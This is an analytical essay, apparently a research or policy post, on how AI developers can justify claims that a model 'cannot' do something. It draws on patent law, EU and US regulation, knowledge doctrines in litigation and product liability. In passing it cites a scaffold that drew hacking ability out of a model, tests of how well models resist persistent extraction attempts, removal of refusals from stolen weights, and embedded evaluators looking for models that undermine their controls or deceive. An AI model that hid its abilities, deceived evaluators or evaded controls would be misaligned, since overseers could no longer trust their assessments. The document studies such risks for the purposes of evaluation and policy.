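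> Between 3 and 14 March we gave the model 300 programs, chosen at random from open-source server software, each with a known serious flaw. It had one attempt at each program, a limit of 500,000 tokens, a plain prompt and no tools. It found none of the flaws. We are 95% confident that it would succeed less than 1% of the time on similar programs under the same conditions. We did not fine-tune it or let it run code, so we do not know what it could do if we had.

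The researcher's later success would not contradict any of this. The public version can be short, backed by the full statement, since few people may read all this detail. In a press release, the developer could simply write, "The model found no serious flaws in our tests, which did not include tools or further training."

### What "cannot" would need

Patent law seldom requires proof that something is impossible, and when it does, as with perpetual-motion machines, physics provides it. There is no comparable theory of what a model can't do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. It gives the example of Project Naptime, a scaffold with which a model exploited 71% of a set of software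 vulnerabilities on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The same model had performed much worse in earlier tests.

The closest thing in patent law is probably the search for earlier inventions. Anyone who applies for a patent is in effect claiming that nobody has published or made the thing before, which is impossible to prove. The patent office doesn't demand proof. An examiner searches for a limited time and, if nothing turns up and the application is otherwise sound, grants the patent. Anyone who later finds an earlier publication can use it to challenge the patent. One could treat "cannot" in the same way, as the report of a search that others may reopen. For that, the developer would have to declare four things:

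- An elicitation budget, meaning the people, time, computation and methods it put into drawing out the ability, including any fine-tuning.
- An assumed user, meaning the most capable person or group the statement is meant to cover.
- A date, because techniques improve.
- An error bound, meaning how likely the developer thinks it is to be wrong.

The assumed user plays the role that the skilled person plays in patent law. In the CRISPR dispute, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board discounted the success of better-than-ordinary laboratories. A developer can't discount exceptional attackers, since they may be the ones it most needs to worry about.

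Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, give a good example of declaring which user a measurement assumes. They measure how much a model would help someone who has general scientific literacy but no special expertise or laboratory, and who can question a commercial model repeatedly. They also list what they leave out, including models that act on their own for long periods. They tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent attempts to extract it, so they report separate scores for knowledge, resistance and the harmfulness of any answers, and no overall total. That seems right, because someone who steals the weights can train away the refusals, and for that user the resistance score means very little. They also disclose that their automated grader scored harmfulness 18.4 points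 higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so they use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

An error bound for "cannot" has to cover untried methods as well as bad luck, so the developer needs an estimate of its detection rate and not just the 3/n rule. Suppose it had spent three more months on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and had still seen nothing. It might then have written:

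> As of 30 June, we do not believe that one experienced security engineer, working for three months with $50,000 of computation and any published technique, could get this model to find the flaw in more than one in twenty programs like these. We put the chance that we are wrong at about 8%.

If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has an ability, and its testing procedure would detect that ability four times in five, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%. The developer should publish both the starting chance and the detection rate so that critics can substitute their own figures.

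Outsiders can check a statement like this. If the researcher was a single engineer who needed two months and used methods published by June, the developer was wrong, but if it took a team of ten the whole six months, the developer may well have been right. One mistake would not discredit a developer that had put its chance of being wrong at 8%. But a developer that makes fifty such statements should expect about four to fail, and outsiders can count how many do.

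### Where patents are a poor guide

Patent rules push toward narrower claims because applicants nearly always want broader ones, but AI developers have reasons to exaggerate some abilities and play down others, sometimes even the same ability. A company might want security firms to believe that its model is excellent at finding software flaws, and regulators to believe that it isn't. A simple safeguard is to require the same tests for both audiences. If the company's sales material reports what the model does with a good scaffold, its safety report should use that scaffold too.

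A dispute over Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how an uncertain estimate can turn into a flat denial. The report concerned how much the company's models were speeding up its own research, which is broader than a single skill, but the problem is the same. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

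METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't clearly false, but it left out this doubt, which readers need to know about more than the estimate itself when the estimate is so close to the threshold.

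A statement about capabilities needs an expiry condition as well as a date. A patent's filing date lets a court ignore later experiments, as the court did in *Ariad*, and whether a developer was justified in March should likewise be judged by the techniques known in March. But a hospital cares whether the statement is true now. Under the EU code, companies must tell the AI Office which reasonably foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing a model. They must also keep gathering evidence after release, from sources such as bug bounties, public leaderboards and outside evaluators. In the running case, the developer could have promised to test again as soon as anyone published a scaffold that greatly improved similar models at similar work.

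Patents are also public. An inventor who prefers secrecy normally gives up the patent, although the US government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret for national security. A developer wants people to believe its account of what its chatbot can do, but it may have good reason to hide the prompt that turns the chatbot into a hacking tool. Keeping the prompt secret may also benefit the developer commercially.

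This difficulty came up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell whether the reason was safety, competition or both. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on them. A developer with a dangerous finding could likewise publish its conclusion and the kind of evidence behind it, and let somebody independent see the rest.

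### What the rules require now

The EU code comes closer to these standards than any other rules now in force. It is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

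The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contain the detailed testing requirements. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model and adapting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. Their elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Expected use includes set-ups that people already use with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't exclude a similar use. If security firms were already running comparable models in scaffolds that execute code, the developer in the running case would have had to test its model in such a scaffold.

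The code also covers the testers' resources. It gives twenty business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most tests, and the team needs enough computation for long runs and enough engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores. In most cases, companies must also bring in independent outside evaluators.

Finally, developers have to add a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. Past accuracy deserves more attention than it gets. A developer whose null results have often been wrong should widen its margin. Developers can't know how wide to make the margin unless they have kept a record of those results.

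Those rules cover how a company assesses risk and what it reports to the AI Office, whereas California's SB 53 deals directly with what developers tell the public but hardly at all with how they test. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law sets no standard for elicitation, and because each company writes its own framework, it can meet its obligations with little testing if that is all the framework promises.

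The rule on misleading statements might not apply to the developer in the running case. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directed the researcher's scaffold at one hospital would probably fall outside that definition, and so would a claim that the model couldn't help with such an attack.

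A ban on misleading statements may also tempt companies to say as little as possible. The required summaries limit this, but they can be brief.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. The most relevant difference from California's law is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, which it could perhaps use to set the elicitation standard that California left out. Both states face federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025, described in *New York Enacts RAISE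 Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

US advertising law is older and in some ways stricter. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so tests run afterwards don't excuse a claim that lacked support when it was made. A company that writes "tests show" must have at least the tests that phrase implies. To decide how much evidence is reasonable, the Federal Trade Commission weighs the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

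These considerations apply well to capability statements. Saying that a model "cannot" do something should require more evidence than saying it "can", because a wrong "cannot" may leave a hospital undefended, while a wrong "can" may disappoint a customer. But the rule applies to claims aimed at buyers, and a statement in a technical report or a letter to a regulator may not count as advertising.

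### How much elicitation is enough

Neither "state of the art" nor "reasonable" specifies when testers may stop trying to elicit capabilities. Google DeepMind's researchers admit that there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough, and nobody else has found one.

Developers commonly respond by leaving a margin. Shah and colleagues describe how developers set a safety buffer, either in months or in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for improvements in efficiency), and then choose test results that would show the model to be at least that far from a dangerous threshold. The buffer gives them time to prepare safeguards, and it makes sense for models that improve gradually through training. It is less suited to the running case, where the scaffold changed but the weights did not. If Davidson and colleagues' estimates are right, one new technique could use up a fivefold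 buffer in effective compute.

Margins may not last either. *Safety Cases* points out that a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

Another answer is to keep going until extra effort stops raising scores. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by varying the number of tokens, and a developer could do the same with weeks of engineering. This is a good way to catch a developer that stopped too early, but it can't show that a developer did enough, because scores may level off with every known technique and rise again when somebody invents a new one.

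The EU code's answer is the most practical. If testers have to match the relevant attackers, they can stop once they have done what those attackers could do. Someone still has to judge who the attackers are, and a test thorough enough to match an amateur may be far from adequate for a state. But people who disagree about who the attackers are can investigate it.

Patent law also has no clear boundary for the number of examples or the amount of experimentation. People complain about the uncertainty, but courts still decide cases. Without a clear boundary, a developer can't justify a flat claim that its model "cannot" do something, because that implies the developer searched everywhere. It can instead state its search budget, so that readers can decide whether the search was enough for their purposes.

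### Evaluators inside the companies

Readers can do that only if the declared budget is accurate. Before GPT-5's release, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. In autumn 2026, developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, where they may be able to check such assurances.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access like an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, and that it hoped evaluators would come to understand its systems as well as it does. It wants evaluators to be expert in how tests go wrong and to hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that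 the team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools. It also reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She has a point, because even a well-informed evaluator's private impression can't replace a test that someone else can run.

Outside review had some effect before this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one because it expected the company to revise the public text. Readers also learned something from METR's warning about the August report that they could not have learned from the public version.

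OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

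NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the scheme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible organisations and that they are doing useful work there.

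For capability statements, what these pilots study matters as much as how much access they have. Apollo and Transluce are mainly studying how OpenAI's models tend to behave, not the most they could do, so their findings won't directly support or refute a claim that a model cannot do something. Transluce's approach would still be valuable if applied to capability tests, because a team that reviewed the quality of those tests could help estimate how often they miss an ability. That rate is the number a developer most needs for its error bound and is least able to judge impartially.

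The timing of outside testing matters as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. In the running case, an evaluator who had worked in the developer's offices from the start could have read the logs of the 300 failed tests and seen whether the model was really trying. They could also have asked the engineers whether anyone had suggested a scaffold that runs code, and why nobody built one.

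## When the law treats a developer as knowing

The engineers' answers could matter in court too. Suppose one of them had suggested a scaffold that runs code, and a manager had turned the idea down. After the break-in, the hospital's lawyers would argue that the developer knew what its model could do, or at least should have known. Which of these they must prove depends on the law they sue under. Some laws apply only to people who actually knew a fact, while others also cover people who avoided learning it or would have learned it if they had been careful. The leading cases are American, and none is about AI.

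### What people in the company knew

A company knows things only through the people who work for it. In US federal criminal law, whatever an employee learns on the job generally counts as known to the company. In the running case, the staff believed that their model couldn't find flaws, so the developer had no actual knowledge that it could. If one engineer had seen the model succeed and understood what had happened, the developer would have had actual knowledge, even if the engineer had told nobody.

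What a company knows is harder to establish when several employees each know only a part. The main authority for adding the parts together is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, presented several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than that amount in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a subpoena.

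The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for bad internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction. Companies divide work and knowledge among their employees, so the court thought it wrong to let a company plead innocence because no single employee knew everything.

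The prosecution also had to prove that the bank had acted wilfully. The jury could find this if an employee had deliberately failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A teller testified that the head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once decided not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". That evidence might have been enough to convict the bank without combining what different employees knew. But the jury acquitted the head teller, so it may have convicted the bank for its conduct as an institution.

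Suppose one of the developer's engineers had noticed that the model often pointed to the right part of a program but couldn't confirm the flaw, and an engineer on another team knew that letting models run code usually fixes this kind of failure. A lawyer could argue that the developer collectively knew its model would succeed with the right scaffold. That would stretch the precedent, in which knowing all the parts of a reporting rule amounted to knowing the rule. The two engineers' observations, even when combined, are only a good reason to run another test.

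### Wilful blindness

Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, to stop people from protecting themselves by not finding out. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) argues that if only actual knowledge counted, the law would encourage people to commit crimes in ignorance.

The modern test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case decided by the US Supreme Court. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him the fryer was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryers to an American company. SEB had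 to show that Pentalpha knew its customer's sales were infringing. Pentalpha replied that it hadn't known about the patent.

The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of such a risk but didn't is negligent. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as enough. The Court thought this too weak, but still ruled against Pentalpha because it could see no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

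Justice Kennedy wrote in dissent, "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He argued that a person can think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since the law often counts a probable judgment as knowledge, and a jury might have inferred from the same facts that Pentalpha actually knew.

The developer in the running case was not wilfully blind if it sincerely trusted its tests. Even a developer that put the chance of a hidden ability at 8% after thorough testing would be far from believing it highly probable. The manager who turned down the scaffold is a closer case. If the engineer had said that the model would almost certainly succeed, and the manager had believed this and forbidden the experiment so that the company could keep saying "cannot", both requirements would be met. If the manager refused because of a deadline,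 it would be doubtful that the second requirement, deliberate avoidance, was met.

Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, distinguishes deciding directly not to know a fact from deciding indirectly, by choosing to learn a different fact instead. Every developer makes indirect decisions, because a team that spends a month testing for one ability has a month less to test for others. It would be harsh to call that wilful blindness. A closer parallel to Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer would be a developer concealing from an outside evaluator a scaffold that its own staff were already using.

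### What an expert would have known

The law attributes constructive knowledge to a party that should have known a fact, even if the party neither believed it nor avoided learning it. For manufacturers, the leading authority is the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when he learned he had the lung disease asbestosis. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. He later developed a cancer caused by asbestos and died before the trial. None of the manufacturers had warned insulation workers about the danger or tested how its products affected them.

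The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, upheld a verdict against six manufacturers. It held each to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must therefore keep up with the science, and a court will presume that it has. The manufacturer must also test its own product, with an amount of research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and can't wait for others to report a danger.

The evidence in *Borel* included a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A 1965 survey of 1,522 insulation workers, many with much longer experience, found signs of asbestosis in almost half. An expert who read the first survey carefully would have seen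 that it was done too early in most of the workers' careers to detect the disease. A capability test that stops a model after a few hundred thousand tokens can likewise end too early to show what the model can do.

The same standard appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) quotes its rule that a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". A seller who tests badly or not at all is liable if this leads to a defect that harms someone. But Lin adds that courts don't generally allow a claim for failure to test on its own. The hospital would have to show that better testing would have made a difference.

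If this standard applies to AI models, it counts against the developer in the running case. An expert would have known that tools and longer runs often improve performance at hacking and are easy to try, but the developer gave its model neither. If the researcher's scaffold was ordinary, a court could well find that reasonable testing would have revealed the ability. It wouldn't matter that everyone at the company honestly believed the model lacked it.

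Some US chemical rules use another standard, requiring a firm to report what is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" it. The Environmental Protection Agency defines this as the information a firm holds, plus whatever a reasonable person in its position might be expected to possess, control or know. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to search its unread logs and report any success it found there. It is less clear that the developer would have to build a new scaffold. Reporting rules can yield very little information if firms only have to submit what they already have. Under the federal chemicals law as it stood in 2010, manufacturers had to submit existing safety data when they announced a new chemical, but did not have to create any. Lin reports that only 15% of the announcements contained health and safety test results.

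### Whether the law rewards not looking

A law that punishes only actual knowledge seems to give firms a reason not to look. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, makes the most detailed case that something like this happened with chemicals. No toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. The argument has five premises:

1. People who say that a chemical made them ill must produce research showing that it can cause such an illness.
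2. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research, and often nobody else will. The chemical's composition may be a trade secret, and by 1987 the US government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 substances.
3. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore usually avoid liability.
4. A manufacturer that does the research may discover a hazard and so supply the evidence against itself. Good research gives it unreliable protection, because only some courts accept thorough testing as a complete defence.
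5. The market doesn't make up for this. As Lin explains, customers may prefer an untested chemical, which looks harmless, to one with some sign of risk, and no study can prove that a chemical is perfectly safe.

If all five are true, a manufacturer that cares only about money will choose ignorance.

The first premise is about proving what caused an illness, not about what the manufacturer knew. The duty to test in *Borel* already existed when Wagner wrote, but firms could neglect it as long as victims couldn't connect their illnesses to a product. So replacing "knew" with "should have known" would not solve the problem alone.

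Wagner proposes changing who has to prove causation. If a manufacturer had not done some minimal testing, a court would presume that its product had caused the plaintiff's illness, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. If it had tested comprehensively and found little risk, it would be immune even if later research showed the product was harmful. One weakness, which Wagner acknowledges, is that a manufacturer with a worrying result from the minimal tests would have no strong legal reason to investigate further.

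Others think the existing incentives are better than this. The economist Steven Shavell argued that if firms had to pay for harm whether or not they had been careless, they would collect the right amount of information about risk. Wagner replies that this assumes victims can get their evidence from somewhere other than the firm. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* attacks a related proposal by the law professor Alexandra Lahav, pointing out that drug companies already have to show that their products are safe and effective, before and after approval, and that a single population study rarely settles what causes a disease.

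The argument applies only partly to AI. The hospital would be harmed immediately, and its records might show how the attacker got in, whereas a cancer may appear decades after exposure. Wagner limits the argument to delayed harms for this reason. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, as the researcher did. And because customers will pay for a model that finds software flaws, its developer has a commercial reason to look for that ability.

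The premises are more plausible for an ability that has no legitimate buyers and leaves no trace, such as helping somebody plan a biological attack, and for a model that a company uses only internally, where outsiders can't test it. Regulation can give developers another reason not to look. Wagner (2004) argues that existing laws often fail to require firms to assess the harm they might do, and impose more regulation on firms that do so voluntarily. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability may likewise have to delay a release or pay for new safeguards. The testing duties in the EU code help reduce this problem, because a company can't avoid them by not looking.

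Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, says that many firms have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that courts rely on. An AI developer could do something similar by restricting which outsiders may test its model and what they may publish.

### When the technique does not exist yet

If the researcher's scaffold used a method that nobody had invented when the developer released its model, the developer could not have read about it. *Borel* limits the duty to warn to dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), the California Supreme Court reasoned that if a failure-to-warn claim depends on what a manufacturer knew or could have known, evidence about the state of the art is relevant.

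Wagner usefully distinguishes uncertainty that a firm could have resolved with a reasonable investment from uncertainty that no feasible experiment could resolve. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to feed it to about three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. By the 3/n rule, showing with the same confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a million would take about three million attempts, all of them failures. A court could not reasonably expect either experiment.

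But "not yet invented" covers very different cases. A scaffold might be new only because nobody had combined a notebook, a debugger and repeated attempts in that way. An expert team would probably have thought of it, and the developer should have too. A new training method, by contrast, might have surprised the whole field. Patent law has a rough test for this difference, since an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person. If the researcher's method was obvious in this sense, the developer has a poor excuse for missing it. The excuse is much better if the method wasn't obvious, though a developer with an expert's knowledge might still have been expected to see more than a person of ordinary skill.

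The excuse also weakens once the researcher publishes the scaffold. A developer that keeps up with the field will then know about it, and a court may presume that the developer does. Lin notes that some manufacturers have a continuing duty to test after sale, for instance where they know of a problem and are still selling the product. In the running case, the criminal copied the researcher's set-up, so the developer may have gained constructive knowledge of the ability between the release and the attack. If it ran the model on its own computers, it might have been able to act on that knowledge.

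### Knowing that there is probably something

Developers know that models often have abilities that testing misses, so one could argue that a developer knows about its own model's undiscovered abilities, at least in a general way.

For actual knowledge and wilful blindness, this is too general. Suppose a developer has a list of 60 serious abilities that its tests might have missed, and is 95% sure that the model has at least one of them. If the abilities are equally likely and independent, the chance of any particular one is only about 5%:

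1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the developer can be nearly certain that it has missed some ability, even though it thinks the model probably lacks each particular one. Pentalpha, by contrast, had copied one particular fryer and had good reason to suspect that it was patented.

General knowledge matters more to what a developer should do. *Borel* discusses an earlier case in which a company sold polio vaccine knowing that about one person in a million would catch polio from it. The company couldn't know which person, but it still had to warn people. The comparison isn't exact, because the vaccine maker knew what the harm would be. A warning that a model "may have unknown abilities" is almost no use to a hospital. If the developer knows that models of this kind usually get much better at hacking when they can run code, it can give a useful warning. It also has a specific reason to test for this,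 and a court could more easily find that it should have known the result.

### What juries may make of the records

AI companies write a great deal down, and a court can order them to hand it over. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly. They expect lawyers to read the companies' warnings to juries and ask why the companies released their products anyway. They write, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", and predict that company lawyers will push the companies to be less candid. They add that the companies will probably reply that they spoke about the dangers often and took pains to protect people.

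Internal test records raise the same problem. A careful tester should write notes such as "we did not let the model run code, and it would probably do better if we had", but such a note is also good evidence that the company foresaw the ability. Stopping staff from writing these notes would give a company only limited protection. Without a note, actual knowledge is harder to prove, which matters most for punitive damages, because those can depend on whether a company knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. The lack of a note does little against a claim based on what an expert would have found, and an instruction not to write things down could even become evidence of wilful blindness.

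In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy draws the opposite lesson from the one VandeHei and Allen expect the companies' lawyers to draw. He thinks the recent cyber incidents involving AI suggest that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as a sign that the safeguards were inadequate, so he wants companies that deploy autonomous systems to document how they control the risks. This is only a prediction, but it seems reasonable. The incidents are much better evidence of what a company should have expected if it released its model after them than if it released it the year before, though jurors who have read about them may find that difference hard to keep in mind.

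## Who pays for capabilities that nobody found

A court can make a developer pay for harm regardless of what it knew. In 2026 several lawyers and legislators proposed applying this rule to AI. The rule would also give developers a reason to look for their models' capabilities, since they would expect to pay for any harm those capabilities caused.

### The same ability under three rules

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an ability its developer hasn't found, and that if it does, somebody will use it to cause $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million. A test costing $5 million would find the ability 80% of the time, and the developer could then fix the problem for nothing. With the test, the expected harm falls to

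0.10 × (1 − 0.80) × $200 million = $4 million

The test prevents $16 million of expected harm for $5 million, so somebody ought to run it. If the developer cares only about money, its decision depends on who pays for the harm:

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test | Does it test? | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for actual knowledge only | $0 | $5 million | No | Victims, $20 million |
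| Negligence | $20 million | $5 million | Yes | Victims, $4 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $9 million | Yes | Developer, $4 million |

If the developer is liable only for harm it knew its model could cause, the test saves it no money, because it already owes nothing for harm it didn't know about. If it tested anyway, victims would still bear the remaining $4 million.

Under negligence, a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that standard, a developer is careless if it skips such a test, but owes nothing more once it has run the test, even if the test misses the capability.

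Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was. It still runs the test, because $9 million is less than $20 million, but it bears the remaining $4 million and will probably pass some of that on to customers. This seems fairer than leaving the loss with a hospital that never used the model.

Negligence works this well only if victims can prove that the test would probably have found the ability, as they can when the detection rate is 80%. If the rate were 40%, the test would still prevent $8 million of harm at a cost of $5 million, but the developer could argue that the test would probably have found nothing. If courts accepted that argument, the developer would have no reason to test.

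Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court may never hear about. If a further $1 million test would find half of the abilities the first test missed and prevent another $2 million of harm, a strictly liable developer would run it. Under negligence, the developer would run it only if it expected a court to know about the test and think it reasonable. A court is also unlikely to call a developer careless for failing to invent a better test. This is a strong argument for strict liability, since developers are better placed than almost anyone to improve their detection rates.

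The argument has limits, because strict liability can prevent releases that would benefit society. If releasing the model would earn $7 million before any of these costs, a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million by releasing it, and so would withhold it. That is the right result if nobody else gains from the release. But if customers would gain $10 million beyond what they pay, society loses a net benefit of $8 million.

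Strict liability is also weaker against small companies. If victims could collect at most $55 million, a strictly liable developer would skip the test, because skipping it would cost $5.5 million on average and running it would cost $6.1 million. Under negligence, the same developer would run the test, because spending $5 million would remove $5.5 million in expected liability.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

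Suppose $3 million of the remaining $4 million comes from abilities that a more thorough search with known methods would have found, and $1 million from abilities that could be found only with a technique nobody has invented yet. Many strict liability rules excuse the maker from paying that $1 million under the state-of-the-art defence, also called the development risk defence.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defence. It thought that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, that liability would encourage safety research, and that a trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would confuse juries. It added that what is knowable at a given time depends partly on how much an industry has spent on finding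 out. The same is true of AI, where developers do much of the research on elicitation.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the court largely changed course. An antibiotic had discoloured a child's teeth, and the manufacturer said it could not have known about this in time to warn anyone. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and confined *Beshada* to its circumstances. But it made the manufacturer prove that the information wasn't reasonably available. The developer in the example would pay the whole $4 million under *Beshada*. Under *Feldman* it would not owe the $1 million, and perhaps not the other $3 million either, if it could show that the more thorough search was unreasonable.

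European law has allowed a narrower defence since 1985. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (C-300/95), the European Commission complained that Britain had made the defence too generous by asking whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered the defect, which sounded like a negligence test. The Court of Justice rejected the complaint in 1997 because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law that way. But the Court read the defence strictly, requiring a producer to show that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The producer's own knowledge and the usual practice in its industry don't matter.

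However, the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated inaccessible knowledge with a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal. By this standard, a scaffold described on a public website would count against a developer, but a prompt that one criminal kept secret would not. The developer in the example would have to pay the $3 million.

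An English judge went further in 2001, in a case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which. The judge held that a producer loses the defence once it knows of the risk, even if it can't find the defect in a particular item. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI, since developers know that better scaffolds often reveal hacking ability. But it would have to decide how specific the known risk must be, or the defence would disappear.

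### The new EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects. The biggest change for AI is the date a court considers.

Under the old directive, a producer had to show what science could have revealed when it put the product into circulation. The new directive also counts the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and being able to supply software updates counts as control. If the developer in the running case still hosts its model when the researcher publishes the scaffold, it can no longer call the ability undiscoverable. It also can't avoid liability by saying the defect arose after release if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply one needed for safety.

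A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any learning the product does after its release. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The preamble also treats a product that is substantially modified, by an update or by continued learning, as if the manufacturer had placed it on the market on the day of the change. A model released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if it is substantially modified after they begin to apply.

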